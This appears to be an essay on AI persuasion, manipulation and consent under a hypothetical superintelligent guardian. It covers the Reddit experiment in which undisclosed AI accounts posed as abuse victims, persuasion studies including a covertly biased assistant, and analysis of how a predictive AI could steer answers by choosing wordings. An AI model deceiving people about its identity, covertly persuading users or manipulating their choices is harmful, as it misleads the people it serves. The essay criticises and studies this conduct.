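The large gap between AI and humans is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they left out posts that had since disappeared. The human figure comes from ordinary replies on the forum, not from a randomised comparison. A delta may mean only that a poster found an argument interesting, and nobody checked what the posters believed a month later. The profiles made almost no difference to the results, although they upset people most.

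The forum's moderators told its members about the experiment in April 2025. Their announcement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists some of the characters the AI had played: a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. The forum bans undisclosed AI, and the moderators said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They also complained that the team had switched from values-based arguments to personalised ones without consulting the university's ethics commission again.

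The researchers apologised for breaking the rule, but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify going ahead. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to obey the platform's rules, but this advice wasn't binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. At first it defended publication, telling the moderators that the risks were minimal and the insights important. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the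 university later said the researchers had decided "of their own accord" not to publish.

### Whose boundary the researchers crossed

The posters had asked strangers to change their minds, so they had agreed to replies that tried to persuade them. But they had agreed to this on a forum where, according to the rules, they would be arguing with people. A reader commenting under Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) objects that this shouldn't matter, because the words have the same effect whoever wrote them and everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym.

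The objection is fair for pure argument. If an AI points out that paying physics teachers more will annoy English teachers, the point is as good or bad as it would be from a human. Testimony is different because the writer's experience is part of the evidence. In this case, an AI claimed to have survived abuse and drew a conclusion from it, but it had no such experience. The posters who read such comments consented to a conversation while misinformed about a fact that mattered to it, so they have much more to complain of than a poster who got only a good argument about teachers' pay.

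The moderators thought the forum itself had been wronged, and wrote that such experiments "impact communities, not just individuals." Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab at Cornell, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the AI comments, similarly argues that research ethics focuses on individual consent and may overlook a community's norms.

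If a forum can have a boundary, the case is easy. The forum had a rule against undisclosed AI and the researchers broke it, so a guardian wouldn't need to find that anyone was manipulated or harmed. If only individuals have boundaries, the guardian would have to ask all the posters what they had agreed to, and some might say they were glad of the argument. Critch's measure of infiltration would be zero either way, because the comments reached people through their eyes.

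### How much AI changes people's minds

Better measurements come from randomised experiments on people who agreed to take part. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. In an average condition, the AI moved people 9.4 points towards its side. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed 26.5 points.

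Personal information added less than half a point, which fits the Zurich result. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence helped much more, raising its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Training also mattered more than size. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, whereas the researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6.

The extra facts were often wrong. In one version of GPT-4o, 78 percent of claims were accurate under other instructions, but only 62 percent were when it was told to use information. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, since telling a model to invent facts didn't make it significantly more persuasive. Accuracy apparently fell as the models said more.

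Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with skilled humans over 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000, but the AI moved people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The gap narrowed but didn't close after 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and studied their own transcripts.

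The gap closed when the researchers limited the AI to a debater's message length and writing speed. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. Listeners' sense that a speaker had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the speaker's claims that were false.

Most of the effect wore off. In the 2025 experiments, people who had talked to GPT-4o kept 36 to 42 percent of the change a month later. In the 2026 follow-up, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

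Consent is an act, however, and persuading someone to act is different from changing their opinion. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI try to persuade people to sign real petitions under their own names. In the second of two experiments, a short conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The methods that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue, the most effective method for changing opinions, was the least effective of eight for getting signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A guardian should therefore worry at least as much about people who are half inclined to agree as about people who are opposed.

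All these experiments paid people to take part in a conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The study gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose assistant. For eight weeks, some participants' assistants covertly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in another group that had a single open conversation on the subject. Positions on payments of $1,500 a month moved by about 1 percentage point in the first group and 21 in the second.

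Four in ten people who used the stealthy assistant never saw a basic income mentioned. Those who did usually got only a sentence or two, so the study didn't compare hidden and open versions of the same argument. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, before it could fade. Even so, users of the stealthy assistant were slightly more likely to find it biased and less willing to keep using it.

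None of these experiments shows what a superintelligence could do. They tested written persuasion between strangers, on questions where changing your mind has few consequences. Signing a petition is a much smaller decision than giving up your right to leave a community. The average effects also fell far short of mind control. But the AI in these experiments was much weaker than a guardian would be, and a guardian wouldn't need a paid survey to get people's attention.

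### A speaker that knows every answer in advance

A persuasive AI can easily meet most of the conditions for valid consent. It can talk only to competent adults, give them more information than any human could, and threaten nobody. Whether their consent is valid then depends on whether the AI manipulated them. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes manipulation as a means of getting someone to do what she wasn't initially inclined to do. Honest advice does that too, so philosophers have looked for what else makes an influence manipulative.

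Suppose a guardian must ask a woman in a strict religious colony whether she wants to stay. It has 1,000 accurate and polite ways to ask, and it can predict her answer to each. She would say she wants to stay if asked in 600 of those ways, and that she wants to go if asked in the other 400. The guardian can therefore get either answer without saying anything false. If it picks a wording at random, chance decides her future, with a 60 percent probability that she stays. Choosing a wording without predicting her answer doesn't solve the problem, because any wording it uses will still be one of the 600 or one of the 400.

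Researchers have already built crude versions of this speaker. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict how far a reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, they used it to choose from at least 12 candidate replies the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of one small model from about 6 points to 9. The Zurich team's tournament of 16 drafts worked similarly.

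On one account, manipulation bypasses a person's reason, as a subliminal image might, but the guardian's question doesn't. If the question mentions thirty true facts about life outside and leaves out thousands of others, the woman may weigh those thirty sensibly and reach the conclusion they support, but the guardian chose which facts she weighed. Sheer volume might overwhelm reason, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages left people less chance to think of objections. But they note that persuasion of that kind usually fades faster, and the AI's effects didn't fade faster than those of the human persuaders.

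Manipulation could also be defined as hidden influence. This definition explains what is wrong with the Zurich accounts and the stealthy assistant, but it also implies that disclosure would put things right. The guardian could tell the woman, "I chose this wording because I predicted you would say yes," having included that announcement in its prediction. She would be in much the same position as the prisoner whose jailer announces each evening that he has drugged the food. Earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite also found that labelling a message as AI-written didn't make it less persuasive.

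A designer could instead define manipulation as exploiting a weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists tactics that fit this definition, such as nagging someone, making her doubt her own judgment, or heightening a fear until she changes her mind. A rule against these would catch a lot of ordinary bullying. To apply it in the colony, though, the guardian must know which of the woman's feelings are weaknesses. If a wording works by reminding her of hell, her pastor will say it appealed to her conscience, and a former member will say it exploited a fear that the colony put there. The guardian can't settle that without taking a position on the religion. The rule also wouldn't stop the guardian from getting the answer it wanted from a calm woman by choosing which facts to mention.

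According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account treats manipulation as trickery, meaning an attempt to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that the manipulator considers faulty. This explains what was wrong with the invented rape victim, since the researchers knew that a reader who believed in him would be mistaken. A preacher who frightens his congregation is not manipulating them on this account if he sincerely thinks terror is the right response to hell. A guardian has no such convictions unless its designer supplies them, and the designer would have to include a standard for how guilty a daughter should feel about leaving her parents.

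The philosopher Michael Klenk has proposed that a manipulator chooses a method because it works and doesn't care whether it shows the listener good reasons. This account seems to fit a speaker that can predict the listener's response best, because the guardian can be manipulative in how it chose a sentence even when there is nothing wrong with the sentence. A system that picks replies solely by how much they will influence someone is manipulative on this account, even if every reply is true. But a guardian that does care about reasons may still find that several hundred wordings explain them equally well and lead to different answers.

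The designer needs a rule for which wording the guardian may legitimately choose. The guardian could choose the wording that the woman understands best, and check by asking her to explain her options in her own words. Someone would have to list the facts she must understand, and her elders would want the list to include the fate of her soul. The guardian would also need another way to choose between wordings that she understands equally well.

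A better rule might be to count an answer only if it stays the same under a wide range of fair wordings. Many people would pass easily. A contented nun would say she wanted to stay however the guardian asked, and a man desperate to leave would always say he wanted to go. The woman in the example wouldn't pass, which seems right, because she hasn't made up her mind. But the guardian still has to decide where she lives until she does. If she stays where she is, the colony benefits from her indecision, and if the guardian moves her to neutral ground, it takes her from her home without her consent.

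### Remedies and what they cost

If the guardian kept silent to avoid influencing people, it would still know what each person would do without its input, so silence would also be a choice with a predictable result. The colony's elders, and any AI they used, would go on talking. The guardian's silence would not make a woman who had heard only them for thirty years any freer from influence.

Giving everyone the same fixed script would at least stop the guardian from tailoring its words to its plans for a particular person. It would also remove the back-and-forth, which adds more to persuasion than personal details do. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message. But the message still moved people by about 7 points, so whoever writes a script has some power over everyone who hears it. A superintelligence could predict how many thousands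 of people would leave their communities after hearing each draft. With a script, the guardian also couldn't answer the questions a woman with two children and no money would have.

Some of the experiments suggest a different restriction, limiting how fast and how much an AI writes. An AI that wrote about 50 words at a time and took a minute and a half over each message lost its advantage over the debaters. A guardian could enforce such a limit on every AI that asks for someone's consent, and it wouldn't have to judge what any of them says. But people would learn less. A patient choosing between two cancer treatments might want all 37 claims, provided they are true. The limit might also do little against an AI that needs only one well-chosen sentence to persuade someone.

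Each person could have an AI adviser that is loyal to her and points out what the other side has omitted. A human adviser probably wouldn't be enough, since coaching helped the debaters so little. But a loyal AI also has to choose its words, and it can predict their effect on her. Its designer must decide whether it serves what she wants now or what she would want after hearing more. If she asks it to protect her faith from doubt, an adviser that serves her present wishes will help keep her ignorant, while one that serves what she would want if she knew more will ignore her request. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even when both sides have equally good AI, the companies that supply it gain power because they decide what it will and won't argue for.

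Waiting periods have better evidence behind them, since persuasion fades. People still kept more than a third of the change in opinion after a month and about a seventh after most of a year, so a cooling-off period of a few days would probably achieve little. The wait has to come before the agreement takes effect, because a person who has signed away her house doesn't get it back when her enthusiasm fades. It also works only if the persuader stays away, whereas a religious order can talk to a novice every day of the year he waits before taking vows.

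Some decisions can't wait that long. A woman whose husband beats her needs to leave tonight, and a guardian that made her reconsider for a year would be enforcing her confinement. A designer might require a wait before people bind themselves but none before they leave. This is a sensible default that matches the medical practice of accepting a refusal more readily than an agreement, but it assumes that leaving is easier to undo than staying. It may not be for a baptised Amish woman. An eloquent stranger might talk her into leaving, and by the time she regretted it, her family would already be shunning her.

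### When a community refuses to listen

The moderators of r/changemyview wanted a right to refuse AI messages on behalf of their members. On a forum, such a ban restricts individuals very little, because anyone who wants to argue with an AI can do so elsewhere. It also lets people who want a forum without AI keep one. The guardian could enforce the ban without deciding whether AI arguments are good for people, as UniGov does with its ban on unwanted broadcasts.

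Suppose instead that people spend their whole lives in a colony whose elders refuse all outside messages, and a girl grows up there without hearing that anyone has ever left or that a guardian would take her away if she asked. She has a right to leave but will never use it. When she turns 18 and says she is happy to stay, she is competent and nobody has threatened her. But staying isn't a choice for her, because she doesn't know she can leave, and the guardian helped keep her from knowing by enforcing the elders' refusal.

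The guardian could treat the right to refuse messages as belonging to each person instead of the colony. That works for an adult who knows roughly what he is turning down, such as a monk who asks never to hear the news. But the girl can't decide whether to hear that she may leave unless someone first tells her that such a message exists, which more or less tells her that she may leave.

The narrowest exception would be a single notice to every member at a certain age, saying that she may leave and how to ask. She could then refuse all further messages. This is far less than UniGov's compulsory class, and it leaves the colony free to argue for staying. It would still override the elders' refusal, and they might reply that the notice could permanently destroy the peace of mind of a girl who has never thought of leaving. The guardian would also have to choose the wording. "You may leave whenever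 you wish" and "You may stay as long as you wish" are both true, but the guardian would know which would lead her to leave.

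## New people and shares of resources in three imagined worlds

The girl in the colony can say whether she wants to leave once someone asks, but she couldn't have consented to being born. A rule against unconsented crossings protects people who already exist, but a guardian can't use it to decide when someone may create another person or what that person should own on arrival.

Three fiction writers who imagined worlds run largely on consent have faced these questions. In ∀V, a utopia by the AI alignment researcher Tamsin Leake, people may make copies of people but not have children. In Tim Underwood's novella *The Accord*, inspired by Scott Alexander's Archipelago, an AI has gathered all available resources for humans to use and fully respects their autonomy, but energy and matter are still limited. The epilogue of Alexander Wales's web novel *Worth the Candle* has no such limits. An all-powerful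 being called the Authority sends an avatar to each person and asks for informed consent before it mends a bad knee or reads a mind. It can create as much land as anyone wants, but it still restricts births.

### Consent to being created

One of Wales's characters asks whether women on the old Earth will still be able to get pregnant. The avatar answers that they must first petition the Authority, and admits that this violates their autonomy. Its reason is that people can't give informed consent to their own creation, and that children can't give it to much else either. The Authority allows a birth there only if it believes the birth will be good, on balance, for both the parents and the child.

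A guardian that enforced only consent couldn't arrive at this policy. Before conception, nobody exists whose boundary the parents could cross. If creating someone therefore never counts as a violation, anybody may create any kind of mind in any condition. If creating someone without her consent does count as a violation, every birth is one, and the guardian would have to let humanity die out. The Authority avoids both results by judging which lives are worth starting, which a neutral guardian isn't supposed to do.

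Leake banned children from ∀V because she found them too hard to figure out. A copy is easier because it begins as an adult and can immediately say what it wants. In the comments on another of her stories, *everything is okay*, a reader asked whether many people in her utopia would want families and be forced to go without. Leake said yes, if no alternative would satisfy them.

She suggested a few alternatives. Two people could merge copies of their minds, and the merged mind could say what it wanted and then agree to change itself until it was reasonably childlike. Or a fake mind, one that nobody has any duty to protect, could occupy the child's body until a certain age, when the merged mind would take over. But the merged mind didn't agree to exist any more than a baby does. The fake mind would have to be enough like a child to satisfy its parents without being someone who could be wronged,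 and somebody would have to be able to tell whether it could be.

Another test is whether the new person would later approve of having been created. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) propose that an AI able to evaluate its own creation should be likely to approve of it. Most people are glad to have been born, so ordinary parents would usually pass a similar test.

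However, a designer of minds could cheat. *The ELYSIUM Proposal* describes OldSteve, a mind that a clever AI has designed to suffer horribly from causes entirely inside himself, and to believe that he has a moral obligation to be created. He would enthusiastically consent to his creation, and nothing would need to cross his boundary to make him suffer. Nozick ruled out a similar trick when he forbade people to imagine inhabitants who want to be slaves.

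To guard against this, Bostrom and Shulman add that we should try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve. That seems right for OldSteve, but it lets the guardian overrule a person's own judgment of her life. Some parents believe that a life of hardship and penance in the true faith is the best life, and their daughter may grow up to agree. To apply the rule, the guardian would have to decide whether she is miserable or devout.

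### Ten people and ninety copies

New people need something to live on, even if a designer has settled who may create them. Suppose ten people share 100 units of energy equally, and one of them makes 90 copies of himself. The table compares three rules for what happens next. Under the bond rule, he must set aside 2 units for himself and 2 for each copy before he creates any.

| Rule | Each of the nine others gets | The copier and each copy get |
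|---|---|---|
| Divide everything equally again | 1 | 1 |
| The copier pays | 10 | about 0.11 |
| Bond of 2 units per mind | 10 | 2, but he can make only four copies |

Under equal re-division, each of the nine others loses 90 percent of their energy without consenting. The copier and his copies now hold 91 of the 100 units, so the others have a reason to copy themselves too. If all ten do, there are 910 people with about 0.11 units each. If only one refuses, that person has about 0.12 units, while each of the other nine holds about 11 together with their copies.

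Taking the copies' resources from the copier's own share protects the neighbours, but it leaves 90 people nearly destitute because of a decision they may not have made. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. If all 91 are the same man, his agreement binds all of them, just as a promise he made yesterday binds him today. If the copies are new people, they are poor because of his choice, more like the children of a man who gambled away the farm.

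Each copy would at least remember agreeing, which a child can't. But suppose the original had planned to keep 9.1 units and give each copy 0.01. He might sign because he expected to be the one with 9.1. The 90 copies would then remember signing, but none would have the share that made him willing to sign.

Once the copies wake, a guardian could ask them again whether they consent. Bostrom and Shulman don't think this is reliable protection, because if employers wanted unusually compliant workers, one such person could copy himself into an enormous exploited underclass whose members would all consent. Asking again also doesn't help a copy whom a thief made without the original person's permission. The thief ought to pay for her, but if he owns nothing, either she starts with nothing or somebody uninvolved must support her.

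The bond prevents this kind of poverty by limiting creation. Shulman and Bostrom defend such limits by imagining a machine that lets people turn garden debris into a baby every few minutes. Most societies would soon restrict its use, perhaps with a bond or a quota, because otherwise a few people could bankrupt the welfare system. A universal basic income has the same weakness if minds can copy themselves cheaply. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that someone who copies himself might have to share his vote with his copies, so that nobody could win an election by copying himself.

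These laws are sensible, but they don't follow from a consent rule. A man who copies himself at home with his own energy hasn't touched anybody. The guardian can stop him only by claiming to protect people who don't exist yet, or neighbours whose shares fall only because the guardian has decided to re-divide them. Somebody must also decide how much energy a decent life takes. If each person needs 2 units, a poor man with 3 can't make even one copy, while a rich man can make hundreds.

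### Rules for the first share

The copying example began with equal shares, but a guardian would first have to decide how to divide what nobody owns. John Locke thought a person could acquire unowned land by working on it if he left "enough, and as good" for others. That condition is hard to meet in a world like that of *The Accord*, where resources are finite and the population may keep growing. Anything one person uses up will be unavailable to somebody born later, so a strict reading of the condition would forbid using up anything.

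Nozick's weaker version of Locke's condition lets a person take something if nobody ends up worse off than if it had stayed open to everyone. Under this version, the copies with 0.11 units have a complaint only if they would have been better off had nobody owned the energy. They might have got more, or a hundred people might have wasted most of it by fighting over it. To judge the complaint, the guardian would have to estimate what would have happened.

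Under Hillel Steiner's left-libertarian version of self-ownership, everyone gets an equal share of the value of natural resources and of what people leave when they die. This works fairly well when births roughly replace deaths. But someone who copies himself can add people when no one has died, so either his copies get equal shares and his neighbours' shares shrink, or the rule needs an exception for copies. The legal philosopher Eric Rakowski, an egalitarian, thought that parents who choose to have a child should provide the child's share from their own. This protects the neighbours' shares but makes what a child starts with depend on her parents' choices, which egalitarians usually want to avoid.

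Michael Otsuka's version of left-libertarianism aims to equalize opportunities for a good life rather than amounts of resources. With digital minds, these goals can require very different shares. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, so the human needs 120 times as much as each of them. That is a reason to give the human far more if the guardian wants everyone to live equally well, but a reason to give the human nothing if it wants each unit of energy to support as much life as possible.

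Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise in which humans share resources with "super-beneficiaries", their term for beings that get far more well-being out of resources than any human could. If super-beneficiaries received 99.99 percent of resources and humans 0.01 percent, a utilitarian who wanted to maximise total well-being would get nearly all he hoped for. Most humans might be almost as happy with their share as with everything, because digital minds could make total resources so large.

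*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that the paper it responds to seems to confuse two ways of outweighing a human. A single mind might benefit more from a unit of energy than the human would, or many ordinary minds might outweigh her only when added together. The 90 copies are ordinary in this sense, since none has a stronger claim than a neighbour. But comparing people one at a time doesn't necessarily protect the neighbours. Davidad's night watchman, which judges the world by its worst-off citizen, would focus on the copies, who have 0.11 units each, and could keep taking from the neighbours until everyone had 1.

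Whether a guaranteed minimum can be kept also depends on the number of people. Bostrom and Shulman suggest, as one possible minimum, that everyone should get at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. For 8 billion people, this would take 0.0008 percent of the total. But if the guarantee covers everyone who ever comes to exist, a quadrillion people would use up all the resources, and a population of copies could reach that number quickly.

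In an archipelago, the guardian could give each community a fixed share, so that a community that grows has to divide its own share among more people. Suppose two islands have 1,000 people each and half the resources each. One keeps its population steady, and the other doubles every 25 years. After 250 years, the growing island has 1,024,000 people. If the guardian then divides everything equally per person, the steady island keeps about 0.1 percent of the total. If each island keeps its half, someone born on the steady island has 1,024 times as much as someone born on the other.

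A poor islander has the right to leave, but it won't help her much unless the rich island admits her. If the guardian forces that island to take anyone who comes, people will keep moving until both islands are equally crowded, which largely undoes the fixed shares. Choosing between the two rules therefore means deciding whether a community may keep its wealth from people whose grandparents had large families. Many religious communities regard large families as a blessing, so neither rule will look neutral to everyone.

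The simplest answer is to favour whoever is there when the rules begin. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence could aim at non-coercion, but that what non-coercion means depends on the world that existed beforehand. Things would keep some autonomy because they already existed, even if they weren't the best possible things to create. That protects existing humans from more efficient replacements. It also treats early arrival as a reason to give someone more, as a first-come rule for Bridgman's mortars would have done.

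### Animals, puppets and digital minds

So far the copies have counted as people, but a guardian must also decide which beings have boundaries. Wales's Authority moves every animal to a heaven of its own without the animal's consent. It replaces the animals on the old Earth with *'spians* (short for "thespians"), lifelike puppets that feel no pain.

A guardian that left animals where they were would have other problems. If a deer has a boundary, a wolf violates it by eating the deer, so the guardian must stop the wolf and find it other food. If the deer has no boundary, a hunter may torture it. A designer could protect animals from humans but not from one another, perhaps because only humans can follow rules. This rule is close to many people's view, but it makes the deer's protection depend on who attacks it, even though being eaten by a wolf may hurt more than being shot.

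Critch's definition doesn't settle who should have a boundary. A deer has a skin, senses and a decision process that keeps it alive, and a bacterium has rough equivalents of all three. An antibiotic crosses the bacterium's membrane and kills it, yet hardly anyone thinks the doctor who prescribed it has violated the bacterium's rights. People who would protect the deer but not the bacterium are relying on something other than causal structure, such as the ability to suffer.

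The 'spians make the problem harder. In the epilogue, the Authority won't punish someone who has done a man a great wrong, but it offers him a 'spian of that person to beat to death. The 'spian can react exactly as the real person would. If the Authority controls it from elsewhere, Critch's measure might detect this, because the influence doesn't come through the 'spian's senses. But a 'spian controlled entirely from within could have the same kind of boundary as a person, so the guardian would still need to know whether it felt the blows.

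Bostrom and Shulman think the right sort of computation can be conscious whatever it runs on. If they're right and someone identifies those computations, a guardian could in principle learn from an object's causal structure whether it has experiences. But identifying them would depend on a theory of consciousness, and Bostrom and Shulman point out that many existing theories, taken literally, imply that extremely simple systems are conscious. Even a correct theory wouldn't show that consciousness is either sufficient or necessary for protection.

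They propose two principles against discrimination. Two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they run on neurons or chips and whether they came from a womb or a factory. A guardian that accepted these principles would protect an exact computer emulation of a woman as it protects the woman herself. It would learn nothing from them about how to treat a deer, or a mind unlike any animal's.

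Digital minds can also exist inside one another. An AI might imagine a character in such detail that the character is conscious, and then torment it. If the guardian treats the AI's private thoughts as within the AI's boundary, the character has no protection. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think that regulators may have to monitor what happens inside AI minds and on privately owned computers. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector that reports any crime and then discards its memory of everything else. The guardian would cross the AI's boundary to protect the character, and it could justify this only if it had already decided that the character counts.

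### Power that nobody uses

The Authority says it values informed consent, but one of Wales's characters, a university teacher, doubts that anyone can freely consent to something so powerful. An avatar has just interrupted his lecture and made his students vanish one by one. It explains that the students are talking to other avatars, because people need information before they can give informed consent. The teacher calls this a show of force. He says that power can coerce even when nobody uses it, because everyone in the conversation knows that somebody could.

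The avatar doesn't deny this, but replies that the inequality was unavoidable and that it seemed better to be open about it. The Authority will give people power if they ask, within limits it sets, but it will always have more. They may argue against it, and it may change its mind.

If coercion requires a threat to make someone worse off than he is or should be, the teacher is wrong, since nobody has threatened him and nothing happens to him when he turns down an offer to heal his bad leg. He has a better case on Pettit's account of freedom, because the Authority could interfere with him whenever it liked, and its honesty about that doesn't make him any freer.

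*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that humans obey the laws of physics in every detail, yet physics doesn't coerce their will. A defender of the Authority could borrow this analogy, but the laws of physics are fixed, while the Authority can change its mind. It has no laws and treats each case on its merits, apart from a few commitments such as never lying. A guardian with a short list of fixed rules would be more like physics in this respect, though people would still have to trust that it couldn't alter the list.

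The avatar later again offers to heal his leg, this time because it expects him to agree, and he does. He might be tired of the pain. Refusing the healing would also have been easier to respect than refusing the whole arrangement. If he stays on the old Earth, he can keep teaching, but the avatar predicts 80 percent of his students will have left for the heavens by the end of their conversation. The Authority would fill their seats with 'spians.
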